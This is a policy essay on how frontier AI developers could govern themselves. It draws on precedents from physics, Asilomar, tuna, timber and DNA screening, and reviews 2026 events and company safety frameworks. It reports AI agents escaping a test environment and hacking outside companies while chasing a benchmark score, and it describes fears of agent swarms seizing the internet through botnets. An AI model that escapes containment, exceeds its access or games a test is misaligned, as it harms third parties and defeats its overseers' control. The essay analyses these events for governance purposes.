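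A gatekeeper doesn't guarantee success. Biology journals tried to restrict dangerous publications between 2001 and 2011, with low to moderate success. Loke thought in 2021 that journals and conferences were a promising way to shape norms in AI, but they have little influence over a frontier developer, which can train and sell a model without publishing a paper about it.

Colleagues find it harder to dismiss a warning as uninformed when it comes from respected insiders. Fermi's decision was persuasive because he was giving up a result of his own. At Asilomar, David Baltimore, Sydney Brenner, Maxine Singer and Richard Roblin supported Berg, while James Watson, Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer opposed the recommendations. Loke infers that an effort can succeed without consensus if a few eminent scientists back it.

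That inference is less safe for companies, because no funder requires a frontier developer to follow competitors' rules that it has rejected. The scientists who lost the argument at Asilomar soon had to take the precautions anyway, because their funder required it.

### From the July incidents to the White House accord

The events of 2026 began on April 7, when Anthropic revealed that its unreleased model Claude Mythos had found security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for almost two decades. On June 4, Anthropic became the first frontier developer to explicitly call for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

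On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a closed test environment, reached the internet and hacked at least two companies, Modal Labs and Hugging Face, where developers share models and code. The agents were trying to raise their score on a cybersecurity test. Nine days later, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three other companies, in incidents going back to April. Reuters' *OpenAI finds evidence other AI agents escaped containment* (2026) reported that OpenAI's investigators had found further escapes, apparently confined to the company's own network.

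Employees responded before their companies responded jointly. On July 28 they published a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary. By the next day, more than 1,200 workers at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Meta and other labs, including senior executives, had signed it (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The signers wrote that "intense competitive pressure" kept any lab from slowing down alone.

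Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company had helped to shape the letter's wording, and Amodei signed it, so it wasn't a revolt against management. The signers wanted Washington to support an international framework rather than leave the companies to govern themselves.

The government's first response was mild. In early August it introduced a voluntary security review of advanced models before release, but NDTV's *Musk, Altman Say They Agree With Anthropic CEO* (2026) reported in September that the terms were still unclear. State politicians were blunter on September 3, when the sponsors of three state laws on frontier AI called the agents' behaviour a "warning shot" in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026).

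On September 12, Amodei (2026) called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for developers to improve their models more slowly. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and that the Hugging Face attack had shown what a swarm of misaligned agents might do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

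Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside every frontier developer, with access similar to an employee's. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and their governments would seek an understanding with authoritarian ones. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him arguing that laws take time, so companies should work on standards in the meantime.

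Anthropic committed itself to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Elon Musk of xAI wrote that Amodei was right. Hassabis agreed with the direction but said the details needed work, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call*. He had already suggested an industry-wide standards body in July, as Sharma (2026) recounts in *From AI race to AI brakes*. So the firmest promises concerned a step that each company could take alone, while a joint limit on speed, which might break competition law, remained an idea.

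OpenAI said on September 25 that its agents had interacted with US government websites in unexpected ways. It paused training of its most advanced models the next day, and on September 28 it delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns (Ortutay, 2026, *A timeline of developments in AI safety*). A company can evidently stop for a while when its own model misbehaves. The employees worried that competitors would pull ahead during a longer slowdown.

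On September 29, ten weeks after OpenAI's first disclosure, the six companies signed the White House accord, which doesn't commit them to slow down.

| Condition | Physicists in 1940 | Asilomar in 1975 | AI developers in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible danger | Present: war, and fear of a German bomb | Present: possibly hazardous experiments | Present: agents had hacked outside companies, though with little damage |
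| Threat of regulation | Absent | Present: scientists feared rules written by outsiders | Weak federally, stronger in some states |
| Small field | Present | Present | In part: few American developers, but capable Chinese rivals |
| Gatekeepers | Present: journals and the National Academy | Present: journals, and later the main funder | Missing: no supplier or customer had promised to refuse companies that didn't comply |
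| Respected insiders | Present: Fermi, reluctantly | Present, against prominent opposition | Present but divided |

The federal threat was weak because the president kept disowning it. Earlier on the day of the accord, Trump promised that the government wouldn't limit AI development, as Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reported. Sanger (2026) reported in Business Standard that he was still calling the reports of misbehaving agents a hoax a week before the accord. The state laws were a more serious threat, but legislators had already passed them, and a promise made at the White House wouldn't repeal them.

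By the calculation above, companies in this position should be willing to make only a promise that is easy to keep. The accord fits that prediction fairly well, since Sanger notes that many of the executives' companies were already taking the steps it describes. He also compares the accord with the 2023 pledges. Ben Buchanan, who helped write those pledges, told him that the Biden administration had known they wouldn't be enough and had followed them with an executive order, which Trump later overrode.

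The division among the insiders probably kept the accord modest too. The Associated Press reported that Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, who both signed, had played down the danger of runaway AI and stressed each company's responsibility for its own products. A text that they and Amodei could all accept was unlikely to limit speed. Huang's position also matters because Nvidia sells chips that many developers depend on and is the signatory best placed to act as a gatekeeper.

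By November, Amodei had turned to legislation, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he outlined a law with audits, evaluators inside companies and limits on speed. Meanwhile, Anthropic voluntarily took some first steps towards the same rules.

### Signs that an attempt is too early or too late

An attempt to slow development is probably too early if its supporters can't say what they would do with the extra time. Amodei thinks this was true of the calls for a pause in 2023. Those models couldn't act coherently as agents or deceive people to any great extent, and he compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By 2026, in his view, models were providing plenty of evidence about what goes wrong.

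Even if he is right about 2023, his argument applies to slowing down, not to every part of a regime. Companies can choose auditors and agree on how to report incidents before anyone knows which limits will be needed. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger thezvi argues for starting early because, without groundwork, companies and governments will either fail to coordinate or have to use much worse methods.

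Another sign that an attempt is premature is that an indispensable participant doesn't accept the danger, as Szilard found with Joliot-Curie in 1939. But waiting for better evidence can make agreement harder, because a danger usually becomes more visible as a technology spreads, and by then more companies have to agree. The best time to start is therefore likely to be a short period after the first convincing incident and before many more companies can build the same thing.

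Whether it is too late to start a regime often depends on how much money is at stake. Axios put the share of the US stock market tied to AI at roughly 40% in July 2026, and Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public. Investors who have paid for rapid growth will resist a slowdown more than they would have a few years earlier.

A race can also be too close to its end for a regime to be started. In its charter, quoted in *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), OpenAI promises to stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI does. But just when OpenAI had most to lose by saying yes, it would have to judge whether a rival met that description.

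Finally, it is too late to restrict something that outsiders already have, such as an open-weight model. A regime founded after the model's release can only cover later models. Similarly, the physicists of 1940 could no longer hide fission, but they could still hide Fermi's measurement of carbon.

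## Choosing the founding companies and finding leverage over the rest

Companies that found a self-governance regime need leverage over competitors that refuse to join, as journals had over physicists in 1940. That leverage usually comes from a large customer or an indispensable supplier.

A company with that kind of hold is an anchor firm, a customer or gatekeeper so important that others must accept its conditions. Maurer found at least one in each of the six private regimes he compared, which covered coffee, tuna, fisheries, lumber, food and artificial DNA. He chose regimes that scholars had already studied closely, and scholars mostly study regimes that were successfully established. His cases show how anchor firms work, but not how often they try to establish a regime and fail.

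### How some buyers can set the rules for all

In Maurer's theory, the anchor firms are usually buyers, and their suppliers are smaller and more numerous. Each supplier has spent heavily on research, equipment and training, and competition leaves it only a thin margin on each sale, so it has to sell a lot to break even. An anchor firm that moves its orders elsewhere faces some inconvenience and may pay slightly more. The supplier has to spread the same fixed costs over fewer sales. If it raises its prices to make up the difference, it loses more customers and may go out of business.

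Buyers don't have to be unanimous to impose a safety rule, because suppliers need volume. Suppose a market buys 100 units, and each supplier has fixed costs of 30 and earns 1 on each unit, so it must sell 30 units to break even. If buyers of 60 units insist on the rule, the other 40 units can still support one supplier that ignores it. If buyers of more than 70 units insist, fewer than 30 are left, which is too few for a noncompliant supplier to break even, so the remaining buyers get compliant goods too.

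The threshold rises with the cost of the rule, because reluctant buyers could pay extra to keep a non-compliant supplier in business. This would take about 0.03 more per unit if they buy 29 units, but 0.50 more if they buy 20. If the rule adds 0.10 to the price of a unit, reluctant buyers of 29 units would rather pay a supplier to ignore it, while buyers of 20 would accept the rule. The buyers who insist on the rule would then need to buy about 73 units instead of 70.

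The threshold is lower for some dangers. The risk of an ordinary accident grows with sales, but terrorists need to buy dangerous DNA only once, so a careless supplier runs that risk from its first day. If it had to set aside 10 against the risk, however little it sold, it would need to sell 40 units to break even, and the strict buyers would need to account for just over 60.

The theory works best if the supplier has to follow the rule in everything it sells. Otherwise, the supplier could run one line for strict buyers and a cheaper one for the rest. Engelhardt and Maurer's *Industry Self-Governance and National Security* models a contract clause that prevents this. It also mentions that the US government used its purchasing power to make a foreign centrifuge manufacturer, Oerlikon Leybold Vacuum, adopt a company-wide policy of screening its customers. Suppliers often extend a rule to all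 their sales even without such a clause, because two sets of facilities cost more than one.

But buyers who can impose a rule won't necessarily choose one that is strict enough for everyone else. In Engelhardt and Maurer's model, buyers ask for too little safety whenever the suppliers' legal liability doesn't cover the full harm, since the price then doesn't reflect the full risk. Fear of a political backlash makes buyers ask for more safety, but it also widens the gap between what they ask for and what would be best for society, because a shutdown of the industry would hurt the public more than the companies, and the companies consider only their own losses.

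### Dolphin-safe tuna

In the 1980s, American newspapers reported that tuna fishermen were killing dolphins. StarKist, the world's largest tuna processor, feared that consumers would stop buying tuna for good. It worked out a standard with Earth Island, an environmental group, and announced that it would buy only tuna caught according to it. Two competitors, Chicken of the Sea and Bumble Bee, adopted the same policy almost immediately.

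By Maurer's figures, the three companies sold 84% of the canned tuna in the United States and had nearly half the world market. Twenty years later, 471 companies in 67 countries had joined the scheme, whose rules require members to pay Earth Island to inspect canneries, docks and fishing vessels. The number of dolphins killed each year fell from 80,000 to 3,000 by 2007.

Half the world market would not have been enough in the example above, but it was enough for tuna because suppliers found it cheaper to apply the higher standard to their whole catch than to keep separate facilities for less demanding customers. The founders' rules were also easy to agree on because they fitted on a single sheet of paper.

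The US government also helped, through diplomatic pressure and its own official standard. Maurer gives it little credit because fishing practice did not seem to change after the World Trade Organization ruled against the official standard in 2012. But that only suggests that the private rule could survive without official support by then. We can't infer from it how much the government contributed to the earlier fall in dolphin deaths.

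### Forests: the producers found a rival

The Forest Stewardship Council (FSC), which the conservation group WWF organised after the rainforest talks collapsed, began with strict rules and much less buying power. It gave timber producers so few votes that they were a permanent minority. Its activist allies tried to shame large retailers into demanding FSC wood. In 1999 the American home-improvement chain Home Depot said it intended, in the long term, to buy all its wood from suppliers that met standards only FSC then satisfied, and similar chains followed. By 2002, companies with about a quarter of the US market had said they preferred FSC. But homebuilders kept buying from small landowners at the lowest price they could find.

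A quarter of the market leaves 75 of the 100 units in the example, enough to support two suppliers that ignore the rule. The producers went further and founded their own certification bodies, now under the Programme for the Endorsement of Forest Certification (PEFC). PEFC recognised the same international principles as FSC but interpreted them more narrowly. By 2012, roughly 10% of the world's forests were certified under at least one of the two standards, with PEFC covering about twice as much forest as FSC. Maurer estimates that compliance can cost up to 10% of revenue, which helps explain why many producers preferred the less demanding label.

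The rivalry had some good effects. Each body needed both producers and buyers, so each courted the other's supporters, and their rules grew more alike. Competing standards can also settle arguments about cost, because once some companies apply a rule, their competitors can't easily claim it is unaffordable. But Engelhardt and Maurer note that retailers routinely accept more than one label, so presumably only the weakest standard binds anyone. Industry observers also complained that the two bodies spent money fighting each other that could have gone toward certifying more forest.

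Food retailers found a partial remedy for rival standards. In 2004, thirteen of them tried to replace three regional food-safety standards with a single new one, but the old standards stayed in use alongside it. The Global Food Safety Initiative, which large retailers had launched in 2000, instead approved the standards it judged good enough. By 2006 it had approved all four and covered about 65% of the world's retail food sales. A similar body could decide which AI audits buyers should accept, though it would be little use if it approved every audit.

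### Synthetic DNA: a strict code, a cheap alternative and a weaker guideline

Makers of synthetic DNA resemble AI developers more than fishermen or foresters do. They sell a valuable research tool that a few customers could turn into a weapon, and a handful of companies dominate the market.

Laboratories order genes over the internet from gene synthesis companies. Scientists rebuilt the poliovirus from synthetic DNA in 2002 and the 1918 influenza virus a few years later, so a terrorist might one day do something similar. Some companies began checking orders against the genes of known pathogens. The US government was also discussing rules, but slowly.

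In 2007, five German companies formed the International Association Synthetic Biology, which drafted a common code. A computer would flag suspicious orders, and a human expert would then examine the flagged gene and the customer. According to Maurer, a biologist with a doctorate might spend up to two hours on an order, when the industry's average order cost $10,000.

A cheaper proposal followed in mid-2009. Maurer attributes it to an American trade association, while Issues in Science and Technology's *Double-Edged DNA* attributes it to the two largest suppliers, DNA2.0 of California and Geneart of Germany. The proposal was to drop the human experts and have a computer compare every order with a predetermined, frequently updated list of dangerous sequences. Other companies objected that this would catch less than their existing screening, and by September DNA2.0 and Geneart had backed off.

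Small newcomers wanted the stricter rule. Engelhardt and Maurer suggest that good screening lowers each supplier's expected legal costs, so a small company needs fewer sales to survive. An established supplier may therefore prefer a loose rule that keeps newcomers out. If newcomers ask for a strict rule, buyers can infer that it is probably affordable. This argument assumes a simple case with one established company and one newcomer, and it may not carry over to AI. Testing a frontier model for dangerous abilities costs about the same however many customers the developer has, which favours large companies.

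The German association met in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in early November 2009 to finish its code. AstraZeneca, a drug company and one of the industry's biggest customers, attended as an observer. Maurer writes that it clearly wanted suppliers to regulate themselves but was careful not to endorse any particular level of effort. Issues in Science and Technology adds that AstraZeneca already required its DNA suppliers to follow screening guidelines. The suppliers could therefore decide how to screen, but they risked losing an important customer if they did nothing.

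Lok, in *Gene-makers put forward security standards*, reported that the code largely reflected common practice, yet many at the meeting would not say whether they would sign. The five German members adopted it at once. According to Maurer, two large Chinese companies said within weeks that they would comply; Issues in Science and Technology names one, Generay Biotech of Shanghai. Maurer presumes they wanted to keep access to Western customers, especially the big drug companies. If so, a code written by five small German companies spread to China without any government's help.

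Two weeks after the meeting, DNA2.0, Geneart and three other large suppliers announced a separate group, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium. European Biotechnology Science and Industry News' *Gene synthesis companies establish measures to counter bioterrorism* (2009) reported that the five together had about 80% of the market. Their protocol was nearly identical to the German code and included human review of flagged orders, so the rivalry had pushed DNA2.0 and Geneart to accept more than they had proposed that summer.

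The two groups mainly disagreed about control. The Germans had drafted their code openly and wanted an expert group to settle the technical details. Geneart and another large supplier, Blue Heron, objected that the experts would not answer to the companies. The consortium wrote its protocol in private, and smaller suppliers worried that it would ignore their interests.

On November 27, the US government published draft guidance that was weaker than either industry standard. Maurer says the American firms had lobbied heavily beforehand. Under the draft, a company would flag an order only if it resembled an organism on an official list more closely than anything else, and the list did not include the SARS virus. Many executives then argued that they were already doing more than the government wanted, and talks on further private standards essentially stopped.

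This is an example of crowding out, in which public rules displace private ones. Maurer's source for the halt is Markus Fischer, the chief architect of the German code, who had reasons to be disappointed. The guidance also seems to have stopped the companies from agreeing on stricter standards, not from screening. The final guidance came out in 2010 as a voluntary best practice, and the industry updated its own standards in 2017, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026).

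### What became of DNA screening by 2026

The consortium has grown from five companies to 36, but its share of the market is still about 80%, according to *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*. Only companies that earn more than $5 million a year from gene synthesis can vote, so the large suppliers have kept control.

A 2010 article in *Issues in Science and Technology* predicted that market forces would deal with the remaining suppliers. Screening was cheap compared with other costs, so a company would gain little by skipping it, and large customers would gain leverage as the industry consolidated. Later accounts contradict this. *Practical Questions for Securing Nucleic Acid Synthesis* notes that experts' time makes up a growing share of the cost of an order as the DNA itself gets cheaper. In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, the supplier executive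 Jason Gammack warned in 2026 that providers that skip screening may win the order. He called the consortium's system "largely an honor system" and asked Congress for binding rules. His company would gain from a law that bound its competitors, but that interest stems from the same commercial problem he describes.

Maurer's theory is consistent with this outcome. If cheaper technology let a DNA supplier break even on 10 units instead of 30, strict buyers would need more than 90% of the market instead of 70%. Large buyers also have to keep applying pressure, and AstraZeneca is the only private customer that Maurer or Issues in Science and Technology names as having done so.

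The US government has since taken the role of a large customer. In April 2024 it published a framework that would later require researchers with federal life-science funding to buy only from suppliers that screened. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it, and the replacement arrived on November 5, 2026, fifteen months late. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that federally funded researchers will have to buy from certified suppliers, which must screen every order of at least 50 nucleotides, the building blocks of DNA. A federal agency will test the suppliers and their screening systems. After a violation, the buyer can lose its funding and be ineligible for more for up to five years.

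The policy will take full effect in October 2027, but it doesn't cover private laboratories, so suppliers that sell only to them still have little reason to pay for screening. Two bills in Congress could close this gap. Hopkins (2026) notes in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that making screening a condition of access to the American market may also spread it abroad, because foreign suppliers want American customers.

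Even a large majority of careful suppliers may not be enough to stop an attacker, who needs to find only one of the others. Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity non-profit, wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen by 2030. Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, 2026) also want to make it hard to tell which suppliers might let an order through. That aim conflicts with the German association's plan to give compliant companies a public seal of approval. A seal helps honest buyers choose a supplier, but it also helps an attacker see which companies don't have one. AI companies would face the same dilemma if they published which developers had passed a test for weapons-related abilities.

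### Who could be the anchor firm in AI?

Chip makers probably have the most leverage over frontier developers. Training a leading model takes enormous numbers of advanced chips, and a developer that lost its supply from Nvidia would struggle to replace it quickly. Nvidia could make outside audits a condition of sale, but it would have to turn away customers that refused, and its chief executive has played down the danger of runaway AI. Google also designs its own chips, and pressure from Nvidia would give other developers a reason to do the same.

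Cloud providers rent out computing power, so they could put safety conditions in their contracts, and they have some idea of how much computing each customer uses. But their independence is doubtful. Google is a frontier developer, Microsoft has a stake in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have stakes in Anthropic. Several developers are also building their own data centres, which would let them avoid a cloud provider's conditions.

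Large corporate buyers, such as banks and drug companies, are in a position much like AstraZeneca's. They want reliable models, they would suffer if a supplier caused a scandal, and they don't compete with the developers. But they are scattered across many industries, and none accounts for anywhere near 70% of demand. An association of buyers could combine their purchasing power, within the limits of competition law.

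Governments also buy AI, and the DNA policy suggests how one could extend its influence beyond its own purchases. The US government attached the policy's condition to its research grants, so the condition also covers purchases by universities and institutes. An equivalent rule for AI could require every federal contractor or grantee to use models from developers with an outside auditor. The rule would still not cover private customers, and a later administration could reverse it. Insurers are a weaker source of leverage because they can influence only developers that need their cover.

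All of these candidates face the objection that Maurer's theory is about powerful buyers and weak suppliers, while frontier developers are few, rich and in demand. A bank that threatened to leave OpenAI over its safety tests would hardly endanger the company. If every leading developer rejected a rule, buyers would have to choose between giving up the best models and dropping the rule, and most would drop it.

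The best reply is that buyers only need to be able to replace one developer with another, not to have power over all of them together. If three leading developers accept outside audits and two refuse, a bank can insist on audits and still choose among three good models. The two that refuse have enormous fixed costs and need revenue to cover them, as the weak suppliers in the theory do. Buyers can therefore help spread a rule that some developers already follow, but they probably can't force one on developers that all oppose it.

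The DNA case partly supports this reply. AstraZeneca pressed for screening but let the suppliers write the rules, and the largest suppliers chose a version they could control. Buyers of AI would probably also get the rules that the leading developers were willing to write.

Even that leverage might not reach the most dangerous work, because a developer can use an unreleased model for its own research. To cover that research, buyers would need a clause like the one in Engelhardt and Maurer's model, which would apply to everything the developer does, not only to the product they buy. A developer that expected a decisive lead from its internal research might prefer to lose the customer.

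### A small strict club or a broad weak one

A small founding group can agree on strict rules because it can leave out companies that would water them down. But its members then bear costs that outsiders, who may include capable Chinese developers, avoid. If customers don't care whether a developer follows the rules, the outsiders take the members' business until the members relax the rules or leave. The excluded companies may also set up a less demanding scheme, as the timber producers did, or worry that the group will ignore their interests, as the smaller DNA suppliers did.

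A broad founding group avoids open rivalry at the start but has to satisfy its most reluctant members. The coffee industry tried this approach in 2001, when Kraft, Nestlé, Sara Lee, Tschibo and the German government set out to create minimum standards for all coffee. Thirty-five companies, producers and campaign groups worked on the draft. According to Maurer, participants repeatedly offered to join if others did, and some threatened to walk out or actually did.

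The resulting code, 4C, covered 240,000 workers, but Western companies bought only about a fifth of the compliant coffee that growers could supply. Growers had paid to meet the standard without getting the sales they had hoped for, and Maurer thought the scheme might disappear if they stopped investing. The code had plenty of members, but its large buyers hadn't committed to buying enough coffee.

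A broad scheme with weak rules can do harm by making stricter rules look unnecessary, as US guidance on DNA synthesis did in 2009. If it admits everyone, it also invites adverse selection.

The better choice depends on how much the rule burdens members and who benefits. Sharing warnings about security flaws is a small burden, so founders should invite as many companies as possible. A rule that delays products needs members who will accept the delay and buyers who will reward them for it. A small club is then the better start, provided it publishes its conditions and admits any company that meets them. It can also give newcomers time to comply. European food retailers announced their targets several years ahead, and suppliers that improved their compliance were more likely to win contracts in the meantime.

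Founders can also begin with the part of the problem on which experts agree. *Creating Enforceable Biosecurity Standards for Nucleic Acid Providers* (Beal and Alexanian, 2025) recommends this for DNA suppliers. The consortium's analysis found that experts agreed on the risk of about 76% of test sequences and actively disputed only 5%, while the rest were too poorly studied to judge. Companies can enforce a standard for the clear cases without waiting for the others. Beal and Alexanian also expect most large suppliers that adopt a standard to support a law imposing it on the rest, because they would no longer lose orders to suppliers that ignore it.

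For frontier AI, the obvious rule to start with is the one on outside evaluators, since Anthropic and OpenAI both promised in September 2026 to let them work inside their companies. Two developers could write common terms for the evaluators' access faster than sixteen could, and corporate buyers and governments could then ask the other developers to accept the same terms. But if one of only two founders withdrew, buyers who insisted on evaluators would depend on a single company for their models, and many would probably stop insisting.

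## Writing rules that companies cannot easily drop

If Anthropic and OpenAI wrote common terms for outside evaluators, they would have to decide whether to promise a procedure or a result, who sets the limits, whether the promise still holds if a rival refuses to follow, and who can change the text. No wording can force a company to keep its promise, but careful wording can make a company that wants to escape a rule break it openly instead of reinterpreting or amending it.

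### Procedures or results

Rules can require a procedure, such as testing a model every three months, or an outcome, such as safeguards that users can't get around. Outsiders can check fairly easily whether a company follows a procedure, but the company can follow it without making anything safer. An outcome rule lets engineers choose the method, which they usually know best, but it is harder to check because nobody can wait for a catastrophe to find out whether a company has done enough to prevent one.

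Anthropic's safety rules have moved from prescribing procedures towards prescribing outcomes. Its first framework, in 2023, specified details such as how much computing power to spend on drawing out a model's abilities in tests. A year later, Anthropic replaced several of these details with general requirements because new research kept making the methods outdated. The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that their models won't cause a catastrophe. Anthropic concedes that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment. OpenAI wants international standards to define good evidence, according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*.

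Until such definitions exist, each developer mostly judges its own argument. Anthropic commissions an outside review about once a year, but the reviewers check whether it followed its main procedures, not whether its models were safe. A regime therefore needs both rules that set an outcome to aim for and rules that require a procedure producing evidence for someone else to examine.

### Common thresholds or each company's own

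A threshold is the level of ability or risk at which a duty begins. A shared threshold lets outsiders compare companies and stops any company from gaining an advantage by choosing a looser one. But rivals may take years to agree on it, whereas companies can set their own much faster. A mistake in a shared threshold also affects every company that uses it.

When companies set their own thresholds, these can differ a lot even for the same danger. Anthropic and OpenAI each have one for AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic's applies if models could replace all its researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automation plausibly doubles the pace of AI progress. The top threshold in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires either a superhuman research agent or a generation's worth of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months.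 If automation tripled the pace of progress, Anthropic might have to declare its threshold crossed while OpenAI did not.

A company can also change a threshold as its models approach it. Anthropic rewrote its threshold for automated research in February 2026, clarified it in April and revised it in July, when it decided that AI which only offsets a slowdown from other causes doesn't count. Anthropic says the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize", which is plausible for something so new. But outsiders can't easily tell an honest clarification from a convenient one. A company could reduce suspicion by applying the old definition to any model already in training.

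### Who can change the text

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees help choose the board. Anthropic must publish the new text by the day it takes effect, so it can change a rule without advance notice.

A company that sets its own rules can relax one after breaking it, as an early change at Anthropic shows. According to its public record of revisions (Anthropic 2026), the company finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline. It then extended the interval to six months. Anthropic disclosed the lapse itself and argues that the old deadline produced rushed, worse tests.

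A joint agreement could make loosening a rule harder than tightening it. For example, any signatory could adopt a stricter limit at once, but a looser one would need the consent of most other signatories and 90 days' notice. The delay would matter most during a race, when a company is tempted to change a rule to release a particular model.

### The Seoul commitments, clause by clause

The companies' freedom to choose their own thresholds was written into the promises they made at Seoul in May 2024. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) sets out eight numbered commitments:

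| Clause | What the companies promised | What each company still decides |
|---|---|---|
| I | Assess risks before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training | Whether to test during training |
| II | Set and explain thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without safeguards | Where the thresholds are |
| III | Explain how they will choose safeguards that keep risks within the thresholds | Which safeguards to use |
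| IV | Say what they will do if a model reaches a threshold and, in the extreme, not develop or deploy it | Whether its safeguards are good enough |
| V | Keep investing in their ability to carry out clauses I to IV | How much to invest |
| VI | Assign roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources | Who is responsible and what is sufficient |
| VII | Publish how they carry out clauses I to VI, unless this would raise risks or reveal too much commercial information | What to withhold |
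| VIII | Explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in judging risks and the framework | Whether to involve outsiders |

Clause IV is the strictest, and the UK government stressed it when announcing the agreement. The clause makes no exception for a company whose rivals carry on. But each company sets its own threshold and judges its own safeguards, so it can comply by deciding that its safeguards are adequate. The introduction to the commitments also lets companies change their approach if they publish their reasons.

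The only firm deadline was to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, later listed twelve published frameworks. Sixteen companies signed at first and others joined later, so at least four signatories were missing from the list. Even so, outsiders could check whether a company had met the deadline, which they could hardly do for a promise to provide "sufficient resources".

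### What the three leading frameworks require

Google DeepMind's framework relies on "critical capability levels", at which a model could cause severe harm without safeguards. In April 2026 the company added lower "tracked" levels. According to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, these trigger a proportionate assessment and safeguards before a model reaches the critical level. ConductAtlas' *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework* reports that an internal body must also approve a safety case, a documented argument that a model is safe enough, before the company releases the model broadly.

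| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What triggers safeguards** | Abilities relevant to chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by misaligned models, or automated research | "High" or "Critical" abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, or AI self-improvement | Tracked levels, then critical levels |
| **What stops work** | For its most capable models, a clear lead without a strong safety argument, or weaker safeguards than competitors that are all careful | High: no release without safeguards. Critical: no further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | No broad release without an approved safety case |
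| **If competitors move first with weaker safeguards** | Keeps its present protections but need not meet its stricter recommendations for the industry | May lower its requirements | Warns that its security measures work fully only if the industry adopts them |

To lower its requirements, OpenAI would have to confirm that a competitor had changed the level of danger, announce the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment wouldn't meaningfully add to the overall risk. At Anthropic, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve a decision to go ahead if it relies heavily on the argument that rivals are already creating the same danger.

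OpenAI had to apply its rule on Critical abilities in August 2026, after determining on August 7 that its forthcoming model Astra might have reached that level in cybersecurity. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the company paused one type of training for its latest models for two weeks, and that its largest planned run remained on hold. Some work on Astra continued in more secure environments. OpenAI restarted the largest run on August 28, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI says upcoming Astra model requires stronger safety guardrails*. On September 1, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that the model did meet the Critical threshold.

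It is hard to say whether OpenAI followed its own rule, because the framework requires a halt until the company has specified safeguards that would meet a "Critical standard". *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out that OpenAI had left that standard to be written later. OpenAI therefore wrote it under pressure and decided for itself when it had done enough. It did put substantial resources into the safeguards, and estimated that monitoring used computing power equal to about 20% of what the monitored models used to run. But a better rule would have defined the safeguards before any model needed them.

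OpenAI was rewriting the whole framework by then, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported. The company does not appear to have published a replacement by early December.

### How Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic had the best-known promise to stop work on a model if its safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) describes a public commitment not to train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable. The first version of the policy "implicitly requires" a temporary pause in training if safety work falls behind, according to a passage quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

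The promise always had an escape clause. Williams and Freund trace its history in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for the research organisation GovAI. In 2023 the clause covered only an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. In October 2024 Anthropic broadened it to cover any developer that had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. In that case Anthropic could lower its own safeguards, though it would also press the US government to act.

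On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced its default commitment to strict safeguards, which it could relax if competitors were careless, with a commitment to more modest ones. It now promises stricter safeguards only if competitors adopt them or if it has a clear lead. It kept the protections already in place but moved its more demanding plans into a list of recommendations for the whole industry.

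Anthropic's main reason for easing its safety restrictions was the free-riding problem. It argued that if it paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense while "competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

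Anthropic also argued that the old policy rewarded self-deception, because a company that must stop when it crosses a threshold has a reason not to notice that it has. Two weeks before the change, Anthropic had decided that Claude Opus 4.6 fell short of its threshold for automating research, but admitted that ruling out that a model had reached the threshold was getting harder and required more subjective judgements than it liked.

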